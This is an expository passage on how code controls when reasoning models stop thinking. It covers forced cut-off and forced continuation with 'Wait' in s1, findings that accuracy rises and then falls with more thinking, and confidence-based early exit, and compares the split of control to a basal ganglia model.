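Code can also override the point at which the network would stop reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did this in both directions with a network of 32 billion parameters. To shorten the reasoning, their code inserted the marker that ends the thinking phase, which forced the network to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen it, the code removed that marker whenever the network produced it and added the word "Wait", after which the network often checked its work. Forced continuation raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems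 out of 30.

In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy first rose and then fell as they forced networks to keep thinking. A network that has the right answer may abandon it if the code keeps prompting it to check again.

With a forced cut-off, the code ends the deliberation, but the network still draws the conclusion. With forced continuation, the code overrides the network's stop signal. If the network then finds an error, the code triggered the second look, but the network found the error. The code in *s1* adds "Wait" to right and wrong solutions alike, so it extends the reasoning without judging it.

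*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025) makes the cut-off depend on the reasoning. When the network reaches a word such as "Wait", the code has it write a trial answer and ends the thinking if the network gives that answer a high enough probability. This shortened the reasoning considerably and slightly raised average accuracy. The code compares the network's confidence with a threshold, so both of them end the deliberation. Bogacz and Gurney's model similarly divides the work between the cortex and the basal ganglia.
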